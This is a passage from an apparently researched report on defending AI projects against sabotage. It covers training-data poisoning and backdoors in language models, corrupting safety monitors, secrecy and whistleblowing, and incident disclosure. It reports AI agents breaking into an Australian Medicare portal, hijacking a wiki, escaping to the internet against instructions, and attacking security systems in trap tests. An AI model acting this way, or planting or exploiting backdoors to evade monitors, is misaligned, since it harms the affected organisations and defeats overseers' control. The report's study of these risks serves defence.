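*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Each received about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

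The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, which taught the model to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, and repeated every set-up three times, for 72 models in all. They gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger, and measured how random its continuations were.

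The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. A hundred were not enough to plant the backdoor reliably, but 250 worked at every model size tested, even though they made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

Further tests gave similar results. In one, the team resumed the training of an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to that backdoor. This matters for a hardened project because companies often get fine-tuning data from contractors, whom a state could infiltrate.

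Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models, or for more complex behaviour such as writing insecure code. It also thinks attackers find it harder to get any of their text into the training data than to produce enough documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to leak data.

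In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme reported on two of these open questions. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor survived, and the agents ran a command chosen by the attacker when they encountered the trigger.

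The researchers tried each request 32 times and counted a success if the agent ran the command at least once. When the trigger was ordinary text that the target's own machines might contain, the success rate was 13% for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. The success rate on a single attempt is lower, possibly about 8% for the largest model. With a rare trigger that the attacker had to plant, the largest model's success rate was only 10.5%.

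The poisoning did not show up on standard benchmarks, where the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and a clean one 58.3%. Hu and colleagues used about 100 million tokens of poison in their main experiments, compared with the 2025 team's 420,000. When they cut this to about 500,000, the attack on the largest model still sometimes worked. They trained all three of their models on the same amount of text, so their experiment does not show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as training data grows. The models were also far smaller than leading ones.

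Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much a data filter would help if the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stays constant as models grow. They assume that 250 documents would be enough for a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training data, though nobody has shown this at that size. If the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker needs a thousand times as many documents, or 250,000, which would still make up only about three-millionths of the data. An attacker who had studied the filter would need fewer, which is a good reason to keep its workings secret.

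### Whether sabotage alone could cause a catastrophe

A well-hardened project can severely restrict outgoing data, but it has to keep taking data in to train its models. Some in AI safety conclude that an adversary who can't steal a dangerous model could still use it to cause a catastrophe. If the model is misaligned and the company relies on monitors to contain it, a saboteur only has to corrupt a monitor, perhaps by planting a backdoor in its training data, and the model will cause the harm itself. If the model is well behaved, the company probably watches it less closely, so the saboteur only has to undo its good behaviour. Simple tricks regularly get models to break their rules, so undoing that behaviour may be much easier than smuggling out terabytes of weights.

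The argument is strongest for monitors. A monitor with a backdoor could pass every routine test and fail to flag only the behaviour the attacker wanted hidden. Canary tests would catch a monitor that had become worse overall, but not one that failed only on a trigger the testers didn't know. Running monitors with different training histories side by side would help, because the attacker would have to corrupt each of them.

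The case of the well-behaved model is less convincing. Removing a model's safety training is inexpensive for anyone who can retrain it, but someone must still make the harmful requests that the model would then obey. A trick that works in one conversation also leaves all the other copies unchanged. A catastrophe without an accomplice would require a model that pursued harmful goals by itself, and Banerjee and Aarne consider it unclear whether poisoning public data could produce a sophisticated secret loyalty. An insider with access to later training would have more control, so approvals for fine-tuning are especially important.

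A state also has less reason to cause such a catastrophe than to steal a model, since an out-of-control model could endanger that state too. It might still cause one by accident, if operatives who only wanted to slow a rival's research damaged a monitor without knowing what it was preventing. The project should therefore protect its monitors at least as carefully as its weights, and keep them running on models it trusts.

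### Sabotage that looks like malfunction

Stuxnet made sabotage look like equipment failure. Clymer and colleagues mention that it hid its code from the Iranian scientists while it damaged the centrifuges. An engineer who trusts a compromised machine's reports will look for the fault in the wrong place. Clymer and colleagues fear that AI agents could compromise a company's development servers in a similarly subtle way and then use them for unauthorised research.

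A project can reduce this risk by sending its logs to separate machines that neither the training system nor the agents can alter. It also needs to be able to repeat a training run. If the same data, code and settings should always produce the same model, a different result is evidence that something else affected the run.

Training runs today usually can't be repeated exactly, partly because computers round numbers. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 in that order gets 1.00, because it rounds each sum back down. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. Thousands of chips working in parallel may add their results in a different order each time, and the tiny differences grow during a run. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out tampering, and call for more research on repeatable training.

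Repeatable training would also greatly reduce the storage needed for records. Saving a 2-terabyte model after each of 100,000 training steps would take 200,000 terabytes. A company could instead save a copy, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 steps, which takes 200 terabytes, and keep only a fingerprint of the model at each step in between, which adds about 3 megabytes in total. Investigators could start from any checkpoint, rerun the next 1,000 steps with 1% of the full run's computation, and find the first step where the fingerprints differ. Checkpoints need protection because each is a complete copy of the model, and the Foundation for American Innovation finds that existing security standards don't cover them well enough.

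Good records narrow down the cause of a bad run, but they rarely settle it.

| What investigators find | Where the cause probably lies | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| An exact rerun has the same fault | The recorded data, code or settings | Whether the harmful change was deliberate |
| An exact rerun is healthy | The chips or the software beneath the training program | Whether hardware failed or someone tampered with it |
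| The model in service doesn't match the approved one | Storage or deployment | Whether someone swapped the model or loaded the wrong file |
| Part of the log is missing | The logging system or an account that controls it | Whether someone hid something or the system broke down |

A log can identify the account that made a harmful edit, but the account's owner may have been careless, bribed or hacked. If the account belongs to an AI agent, the company can rerun the task with fresh copies of the model. If the copies often make the same edit, the fault probably lies in the model. If they never do, someone may have stolen the agent's login, or the agent may have read hostile instructions that were missing from the test.

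If a project blames an enemy for damage its own model caused, it will change passwords, question its staff and look for a spy while the model stays in use, perhaps helping with the repairs. The opposite mistake is just as harmful, because a company that blames its model for a fault caused by data an enemy poisoned may retrain it on the same data. Falsely accusing a foreign government could also provoke retaliation, particularly where states already expect to sabotage each other's projects.

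Executives may prefer to blame a foreign intelligence service because that is less embarrassing than admitting they failed to control a model. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face became public before OpenAI traced it to its own models, which shows how easily an AI's actions could be mistaken for an outsider's. OpenAI had the records to make the connection, but a company with poor logs might have kept looking for hackers.

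Idle chips are expensive, and the resulting pressure to restart a training run makes a wrong diagnosis more likely. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends that the industry agree on categories for AI incidents, including poisoned checkpoints and manipulated training data, and prepare a response plan for each. Such a plan could require investigators to check the data, the machines and the model before training resumes, even when one explanation looks obvious.

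## Secrecy that shuts out outside checks

Good logs and test records can expose a wrong diagnosis, but only to people allowed to read them. A company that fears foreign spies has reason to keep that group small, but this also keeps out independent researchers, regulators and other developers, who might notice what its own staff have missed.

### What attackers want and what checkers need

Some information is much more useful to an attacker than to someone checking whether a model is safe, and some is much more useful to the checker.

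| Information | Use to an attacker | Use to an outside checker |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of the model | Direct study of its internals |
| Training methods | Better models for the same money | Clues to why a model misbehaves |
| Security layouts | A map of the ways in | Little, except to a security auditor |
| Test results | A rough idea of what the model can do | Evidence of how dangerous it is |
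| Incident reports | Hints about weak points, until someone fixes them | A warning to look for the same fault elsewhere |
| Safety methods | Sometimes a more useful model | A chance to find flaws in the method |

Some information that outsiders need to check a company's safety would also help attackers. Attackers can exploit an unrepaired flaw described in an incident report, and a state can use a test result to choose which company to target. Usually a company can still publish what happened and withhold the technical details until it has fixed the problem.

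A project under threat tends to keep even harmless information secret because the reviewers who decide what to release have lopsided incentives. A reviewer who lets a secret out may lose their job, while one who blocks a useful safety paper will probably face no consequences.

Leaders of an AI project may want secrecy for reasons unrelated to spies, and foreign espionage gives them a respectable justification for it. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 essay, expects the leaders of a project to build AGI (AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task) to fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown. The leaders of the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

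### RAND's levels for research methods

RAND's study of research methods uses the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as new model designs and ways to train a finished model further or run it cheaply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for model weights.

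Of the 44 listed ways to steal an insight, 38 come from the earlier study of weights. The six new ones, such as reading a colleague's screen or getting a former employee to talk, mostly exist because people can see, hear and remember ideas. The experts at RAND's workshop repeatedly named human spying as their greatest concern.

RAND's main defence is to divide the company into compartments, so that people see only the information they need for their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. A researcher on the data team needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

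| Level | Barriers between teams | How the data researcher gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Ordinary logins | She reads the whole recipe in the training team's files |
| ISL2 | Informal "need to know" | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Codenamed compartments with their own confidentiality agreements | A cleared colleague writes a summary without the recipe's details, and the transfer triggers an alert |
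| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique mark |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so an administrator passes on her request and staff carry the summary over by hand |

A thief who steals one employee's password can read everything at ISL1. ISL5 limits even a spy on the staff to one compartment, so a foreign service needs a separate operation for each.

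Compartments can also restrain a misaligned model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with broad access may reveal protected material to staff who should not see it. A company that applies the same boundaries to its models can keep them from reading the files that describe how its monitors work, which makes the monitors harder to evade.

RAND expects ISL1 and ISL2 to cause little disruption, but expects ISL4 and ISL5 to reshape how a company works. ISL5 bans remote work on insights, restricts travel and may require staff to live on site. The experts broadly agreed that such measures were burdensome but disagreed about whether the protection justified them.

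RAND takes no position on which insights a company should keep secret, and it allows different levels for different assets. A company could protect its weights at level 4 and its research methods at level 2. This flexibility matters for safety because the scheme doesn't require a company to guard findings about a model's bad behaviour as closely as the recipe that produced the model.

### How compartments slow safety findings

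Suppose a safety team notices that models trained since March hide their mistakes more often, and the cause is a small change to the training recipe. At ISL1, a safety researcher can look up what changed in March, but at ISL3 or above she has to ask for a summary. Its writer may leave out the change because it seems trivial, and she can't ask about a detail she doesn't know exists.

If the company has ten teams of 50 people and shares everything, 500 people could connect the behaviour with the recipe, but nobody can if one sealed compartment holds the test results and another holds the recipe. The teams can still solve the problem by exchanging summaries. If each exchange takes three working days and the diagnosis needs six exchanges, though, it will take 18 working days instead of perhaps an afternoon, and the faulty recipe could be in use throughout.

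Findings can fail to reach the right person even without formal barriers, as OpenAI's missed warning about its agents' message board showed. Compartments would add to this difficulty by prohibiting people from passing on some warnings.

RAND's ISL5 rules out the obvious remedy of letting a few safety researchers see into every compartment. It forbids such broad access to the most sensitive compartments because anyone who can see the whole is an ideal target for a spy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the rule particularly hampers AI research, which often depends on combining ideas from different areas.

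An easier remedy is to classify safety findings separately. RAND gives five examples of where a company might draw boundaries, such as between existing capabilities and future research, but none of them separates safety findings from the rest. A finding such as "Models trained since March hide their mistakes" reveals almost nothing about the training recipe. A company could send it to all its researchers on the day the safety team writes it, and keep the recipe restricted while a small cleared group looks for the cause.

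### The case against training in secret

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* estimates that companies typically announce a new ability three to nine months after they develop it. It predicts that this gap will widen as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will need to know what a project is doing. A few dozen staff would judge whether the newest models were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Officials would hesitate to consult outside experts, since each additional person might leak.

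The most dangerous faults are those that lead a model to hide them. Engineers can find and repair many other faults because the model still accepts correction. The essay argues that once a model is more capable than its overseers and has wide access, a single fault that it hides could be catastrophic. The essay expects a hurried project to produce at least a few such faults, and considers the most likely result to be a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is safe.

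Outside scrutiny would make such a fault more likely to be found. If each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of spotting it, 30 reviewers have a 26% chance and 300 have a 95% chance. Reviewers inside one company are not independent, though, because they have learned from each other, use the same tools and want the same product to succeed. Adding an outsider therefore helps more than adding another insider, as long as the outsider can see enough of the model to do the work.

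Secrecy also makes it easier for the people in charge to abuse their position. The essay describes scenarios in which leaders ask their AI how to avoid prosecution for earlier recklessness, or use it to take over the government. It predicts that they would tell the US president about the project, because a president who learned of it from a whistleblower might shut it down. A president who already knew would instead think "Traitor!" and could help discredit the whistleblower.

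These are predictions about a project that may never exist, and the essay's author admits to limited confidence in them. He or she once believed that openness would worsen the race, but now thinks that rivals will race as hard as they can anyway and that China will find out what is happening. The evidence for the claim about China is mostly the Manhattan Project, which kept its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. One precedent can't show that every secret will leak. Learning that a powerful model exists is also easier for a foreign service than obtaining the code and weights.

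Openness might not spread power either. One reader, replying to the essay, argues that whoever chooses the AI's goals will hold the power in any case, and that a government that learned of the project would take it over. This is a fair objection to the hope that publicity would prevent a power grab, but it doesn't affect the argument that more reviewers would catch more faults.

### The case for secrecy

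"Lock Down the Labs", Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay on security in Situational Awareness, uses the same wartime history to argue the opposite. He writes that the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues in 1939 and 1940 to stop publishing work on nuclear fission, but most rebuffed him. In Aschenbrenner's account, the scientists accepted secrecy just in time, as Enrico Fermi was finding that graphite looked suitable for a reactor.

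He thinks secrecy serves safety by protecting the lead that leaves time for caution. He estimated in 2024 that the best research methods would be worth at least as much to China as a tenfold increase in computing power. He also thinks a company can keep them secret, because only dozens of people need the full details of any one breakthrough, and some trading firms already protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

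The strength of this argument depends on how long a secret stays valuable. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some methods give an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years. If a rival would discover a method independently in three months, even perfect secrecy preserves that part of the lead for only three months. RAND gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite reportedly using much less computing power, partly because of new methods it developed itself.

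Aschenbrenner's argument also justifies only part of the security regime he proposes. It supports hiding weights and training methods, since a rival could use them to catch up, but gives much less reason to hide incidents, safety tests or evidence that a model is under control. Rigid separation of teams, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave would restrict information about all of these. They would also create the kind of small, closed group that worries opponents of secret training.

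### Publishing safety methods while keeping capabilities private

The online essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that governments running AI projects publish their alignment methods (techniques for making models pursue intended goals), along with the code, tests and results that let others reproduce them. The governments would keep secret the methods that make models more powerful.

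Suppose the United States invents a better way to detect deceptive answers from AI models. If it classifies the method, its rivals will be no less likely to lose control of their own AI. An out-of-control AI could harm every country, so the United States would benefit from publishing the method and letting rivals make their models safer, and it would still keep its lead in capability.

The main objection is that some methods improve safety and capability together. The essay's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This made models better at following instructions and also much more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same technique to show how valuable a stolen insight can be, since a rival who had learned it before publication could have improved every later model it trained.

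The essay concedes the point and places methods on a spectrum. Monitoring systems, safety tests and tools for studying a model's internals mostly improve safety, so states should publish them. For mixed methods, states should remove the details that boost capability, even if outsiders then find the results harder to reproduce. Where states can't separate the safety details from the capability details, the essay accepts a small loss of advantage. This is reasonable, but it contradicts the essay's claim that publishing alignment methods has no strategic downside.

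Publishing even a pure safety method can speed up a rival's AI research. A company that can't trust its AI agents has to check their work, and a reliable way of making them trustworthy would let it hand over more research to them with fewer checks. Publication would then make each of the rival's models less dangerous but help it build the next one sooner. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how dangerous the rival's models would otherwise be. The benefit is probably greater for a method that catches a model trying to disable its monitors.

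Publishing a defence can also help attackers, as with data filters, and a developer could train a model to pass a published test without making it safer. A project can reduce both problems by publishing how a method works and how often it fails, while withholding the exact settings, the trigger phrases it searches for and a set of unused test questions.

*Training AGI in Secret* goes further. It recommends that companies publish the scores of their best internal models and a safety case, a structured argument that those models are acceptably safe. It also recommends that they give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. The essay claims that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem.

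That access would conflict with the SL5 draft, which bars anyone outside the company from using a model on the isolated network. Thousands of remote users would also be harder to vet than a few visiting inspectors. The published scores and safety case don't have this problem, because a company can release a document without connecting anything to the internet. The company does need to edit the safety case, since a full account of how its monitors work would help anyone trying to get past them, including the models.

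The harder question is who decides what counts as a safety method. A project that classifies its own findings would have a strong incentive to call an embarrassing result a capability secret. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that an independent technical body decide, but predicts that states will resist. It compares the rule to freedom-of-information laws and government inspectors, which agencies don't adopt voluntarily.

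### People who report dangers

If a project publishes little, outsiders depend on its staff to tell them when something is wrong. Many measures against spies also restrict or monitor these staff. Under RAND's ISL3, staff sign a confidentiality agreement for each compartment. At ISL4, security staff combine records of building entry, travel, unusual meetings and private communications to look for signs of betrayal. Reviewers check papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work.

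An engineer who meets a regulator can leave very similar traces to one who meets a foreign agent: unusual document searches, an unexplained meeting and a message to a stranger. Another ISL4 measure, the canary trap, involves distributing slightly different versions of a document so that a leaked copy identifies its source. It identifies someone who warned a journalist about a hidden danger just as well as someone who sold the document.

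Compartments also weaken the evidence a worried employee can offer. Someone who sees only the test results can't say whether the company has already fixed a fault they reveal, so managers can dismiss the complaint as uninformed. At ISL5, the employee may not even know which colleagues could back up the complaint.

RAND includes whistleblower reporting and protection in its measures for ISL2 and every higher level. That protection needs more support as companies monitor their staff more closely. A company could state in each confidentiality agreement that staff may still report to named authorities. It could also exempt its reporting channel from insider monitoring and give the people who run the channel clearance for every compartment. Without that clearance, an employee might need approval from the managers involved in a problem before describing it.

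*Training AGI in Secret* recommends that staff be free to criticise their company's safety case in public without submitting their posts for review. This is incompatible with ISL4. A compromise would let reviewers remove technical details within a fixed number of days but not change or block an employee's conclusion. An employee could then say publicly that a model had failed a safety test, but not how the company trained it.

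Legal protection for AI whistleblowers in the United States is narrow. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish employees who assess or manage critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer in another role who discovers such a danger may not have this special protection. The law covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and managers who can investigate, but not to the press. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. As a state law, it can't authorise anyone to disclose what the federal government has classified.

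If companies had a duty to report incidents, disclosure would depend less on individual courage. Fortune (2026) reports that no American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents such as one in which its agents hijacked a German wiki. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but would not say when.

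### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and nearly three months passed before the company told the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

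| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
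| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States, and also reports that OpenAI learned of it in August. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

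The flaw stayed open for 88 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then went at least 29 more days without telling the government. Services Australia took the remaining five days to close the flaw.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. He did not say the delay was meant to protect model weights, research methods or the company's defences against spies.

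Security concerns could have justified keeping the breach from the public until the government had fixed the flaw, since publicity might have attracted other hackers. They did not justify keeping it from Services Australia, the only organisation able to fix the flaw. A company has to decide who should be told as well as what to keep secret.

The government also wanted to control what was published about the breach. On 18 September, three days after the portal went offline, the cybersecurity chief of Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. His staff were still checking logs and repairing code, so there was some technical reason for caution. But emails from the minister's office show that officials also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they did.

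The case shows how much outsiders depend on a developer's willingness to disclose problems. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. A more secretive project could have used its secrecy rules as an excuse not to send one, and no outsider could have checked whether the excuse was valid.

OpenAI has since promised to notify affected organisations before it fully understands an incident. Kwon said OpenAI had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering. Under a 15-day limit like the EU's, counted from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks before it did.

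A voluntary scheme has a larger gap. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September with six incident reports, set out how the company would investigate and disclose such behaviour. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI had discovered at least two of the incidents on 25 May, 114 days earlier. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months late.

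Under the framework, any employee can flag a case. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where the company may have to notify an outside organisation, have no fixed timetable. Outsiders could therefore wait longest to learn about the incidents that matter most to them.

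### What rivals infer from silence

Foreign governments also have to judge a project from the outside. A state that can't tell whether a closed datacentre is training a chatbot or automating weapons research may plan for the worse possibility. Where states rely on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction for deterrence, a wrong guess could lead to an attack, so secrecy meant to prevent sabotage could help provoke it.

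How much a government can infer from a project's silence depends on what other projects do. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular project is racing for a decisive military advantage. If every project is silent, its estimate should stay at 10%. But if 80% of harmless projects publish their safety results and no dangerous ones do, the government should raise its estimate for a silent project to about 36%. As openness becomes normal, a harmless project that stays secret will therefore draw more suspicion.

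Publication can also alarm rivals. If a company announced a sudden leap in its models' ability to do AI research, a nervous government might decide that it was time to attack. *Training AGI in Secret* discounts this danger because it assumes that rivals are already racing and know about the progress, but a government that had underestimated the project would react differently.

It would help if companies reported incidents and safety results every month, whether the news was good or bad. A report then wouldn't signal a crisis, and outsiders would have a reason to ask questions if one were missing. Each company would still choose what to include, so rivals would have to decide how far to trust its reports.

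## Hardening that cuts testing or makes a system harder to stop

Secrecy keeps outsiders from finding a project's problems, and some other defences against sabotage make it harder for the project's own staff to find a dangerous fault or to stop the model once they find one. A security team could make a good case for each of four such steps: rushing a fix past review, replacing public software with in-house tools, giving staff's work to AI agents, and keeping spare copies of the model running at several sites. The security reasons are mostly documented, but the claims of harm to safety rely more on inference, because no AI company appears to have publicly described taking any of these steps out of fear of a foreign state.

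### Emergency fixes that skip review

Suppose a company discovers a flaw in the software that connects a weight enclave to the wider network, and an attacker has a 2% chance of finding and using it on any given day. If the fix goes through normal change control and takes ten days, the attacker has an 18% chance of getting in first. If an engineer installs the fix within a day, the chance is 2%.

An unreviewed fix can do more damage than the attack it prevents. In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update to help its software recognise new attack methods. It released such updates to everyone at once to keep up with attackers, and a fault in its automatic checks let a defective file through. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines needed repair by hand.

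Those crashes were obvious, but a failure in an AI project might not be. A hurried network change could cut off the monitor that reads a model's chain of thought while the model kept running, and staff might take the lack of alerts to mean that nothing was wrong. An attacker could also create an emergency to get a prepared change through the faster route. A misaligned model could do the same by reporting an urgent flaw and supplying the patch. Nobody has reported such a case, but OpenAI said in August 2026 that it expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models. Models would then probably write many of the urgent patches.

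A company can avoid most of this danger if its emergency rules allow only changes that tighten control. One engineer could then immediately block traffic, cancel permissions or stop a job, but any change that added code, restored access or touched a monitor would still need review. Closing the flawed connection for ten days protects the enclave at least as well as a same-day patch, though the project loses ten days' work. If that delay is too long, the project could install the patch immediately, check before work resumes that the monitors still catch known bad behaviour, and set the connection to close after three days unless a reviewer has approved the patch.

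### OpenAI's halt in August 2026

OpenAI stopped work in a comparable situation, although the danger came from its own model. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

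OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates this conclusion to the night before the announcement. The company paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls on isolation, monitoring and protection of the weights. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, required it to slow development until the safeguards were ready. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

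The halt was short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, three weeks after the announcement, while still holding back some smaller experiments. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

The company used part of the delay for more testing. It turned the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, into a trap that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests that simulated the original environment, and Astra never did. The published figures don't show whether Astra is better behaved or recognised the trap, which a more capable model is more likely to do.

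In this case a security rule slowed a project and led to more safety testing. It worked because the company had committed to it in advance, and because it applied as soon as the company could no longer rule out the danger. But OpenAI wrote the rule, decided whether Astra met the threshold and judged its own safeguards. A halt also reduces this kind of danger, since a model that isn't running can't attack anyone. If the danger were a rival state about to sabotage the project, the project's leaders might decide to finish sooner and test less.

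The stricter controls did not prevent another lapse. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a report in Russian. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models for the second time in three months, and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The company announced this on 23 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

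### Shorter tests to reduce exposure

A security team may also want to shorten testing of a new model. Testing gives more people, machines and outside contractors access to the model, any of which a foreign service could target, and the model may have few of its final safeguards at that stage.

Test periods have varied a great deal, though nobody has shown that security was the reason. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says that METR had three weeks with GPT-5 before release and that OpenAI's own tests may have lasted longer. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

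Short tests are most likely to miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous on average once every 100,000 hours of work, and testers run it for 2,000 hours a day, they have about a 34% chance of seeing the failure in three weeks and a 97% chance in six months. They could make up for a shorter test by running more copies at once, but that wouldn't reveal a failure that appears only after a single copy has worked on a problem for a long time.

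OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks produced new failures that the company's existing tests had not caught. In one case, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access.

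A company can reduce exposure without shortening the tests by keeping the model on the isolated network throughout and letting few people access the weights. It could also set a test's length by hours of use and the duration of the longest task, rather than by a calendar date, so that nobody could declare testing finished early because a threat had appeared.

### In-house tools in place of public software

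In February 2024 a backdoor appeared in xz Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who ran the project. Nobody has proved who was behind the name, although many security researchers suspect a state. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the backdoor 34 days after the first affected version came out. He found it while investigating why remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual.

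A company that wrote its own compression tool would have been safe from Jia Tan's backdoor. An AI developer's research code depends on many such packages, many of them maintained by volunteers, and a state needs to corrupt only one. RAND's measures for SL5 therefore include strict limits on outside software, such as accepting only what the company writes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source.

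But Freund did not work for the project, and he found the backdoor because he used the tool. Suppose each organisation that uses a tool has a 0.1% chance of noticing a particular flaw in a year. If 10,000 organisations use it, at least one will almost certainly notice the flaw that year. If the only users are 20 teams inside one company, the chance that any of them notices is about 2%. Keeping the code private makes flaws harder for attackers to find, but only until they steal a copy. The company would also have to hire many engineers to replace so much software, and any of them could plant a flaw.

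For AI safety, the loss of outside users matters most in software that tests or monitors models. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes the code of Inspect, its tool for testing AI models, so a developer, a government and a university can run the same test and compare results. If a company used a private tool, a scoring bug that hid dangerous behaviour could go unnoticed for years, because no outsider would run the same code and get a different result. This is an inference from how people find bugs in general, and no AI developer has reported such a case.

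AI models may reduce the disadvantage of private code. In a test built on V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, OpenAI found that Astra discovered and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Astra also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to take full control of it. Many people had used and examined software of this kind without reporting those flaws, so wide use doesn't guarantee security, and a company could have a model search its private code just as thoroughly. But it should not rely on the model it wants to contain to check the containment software.

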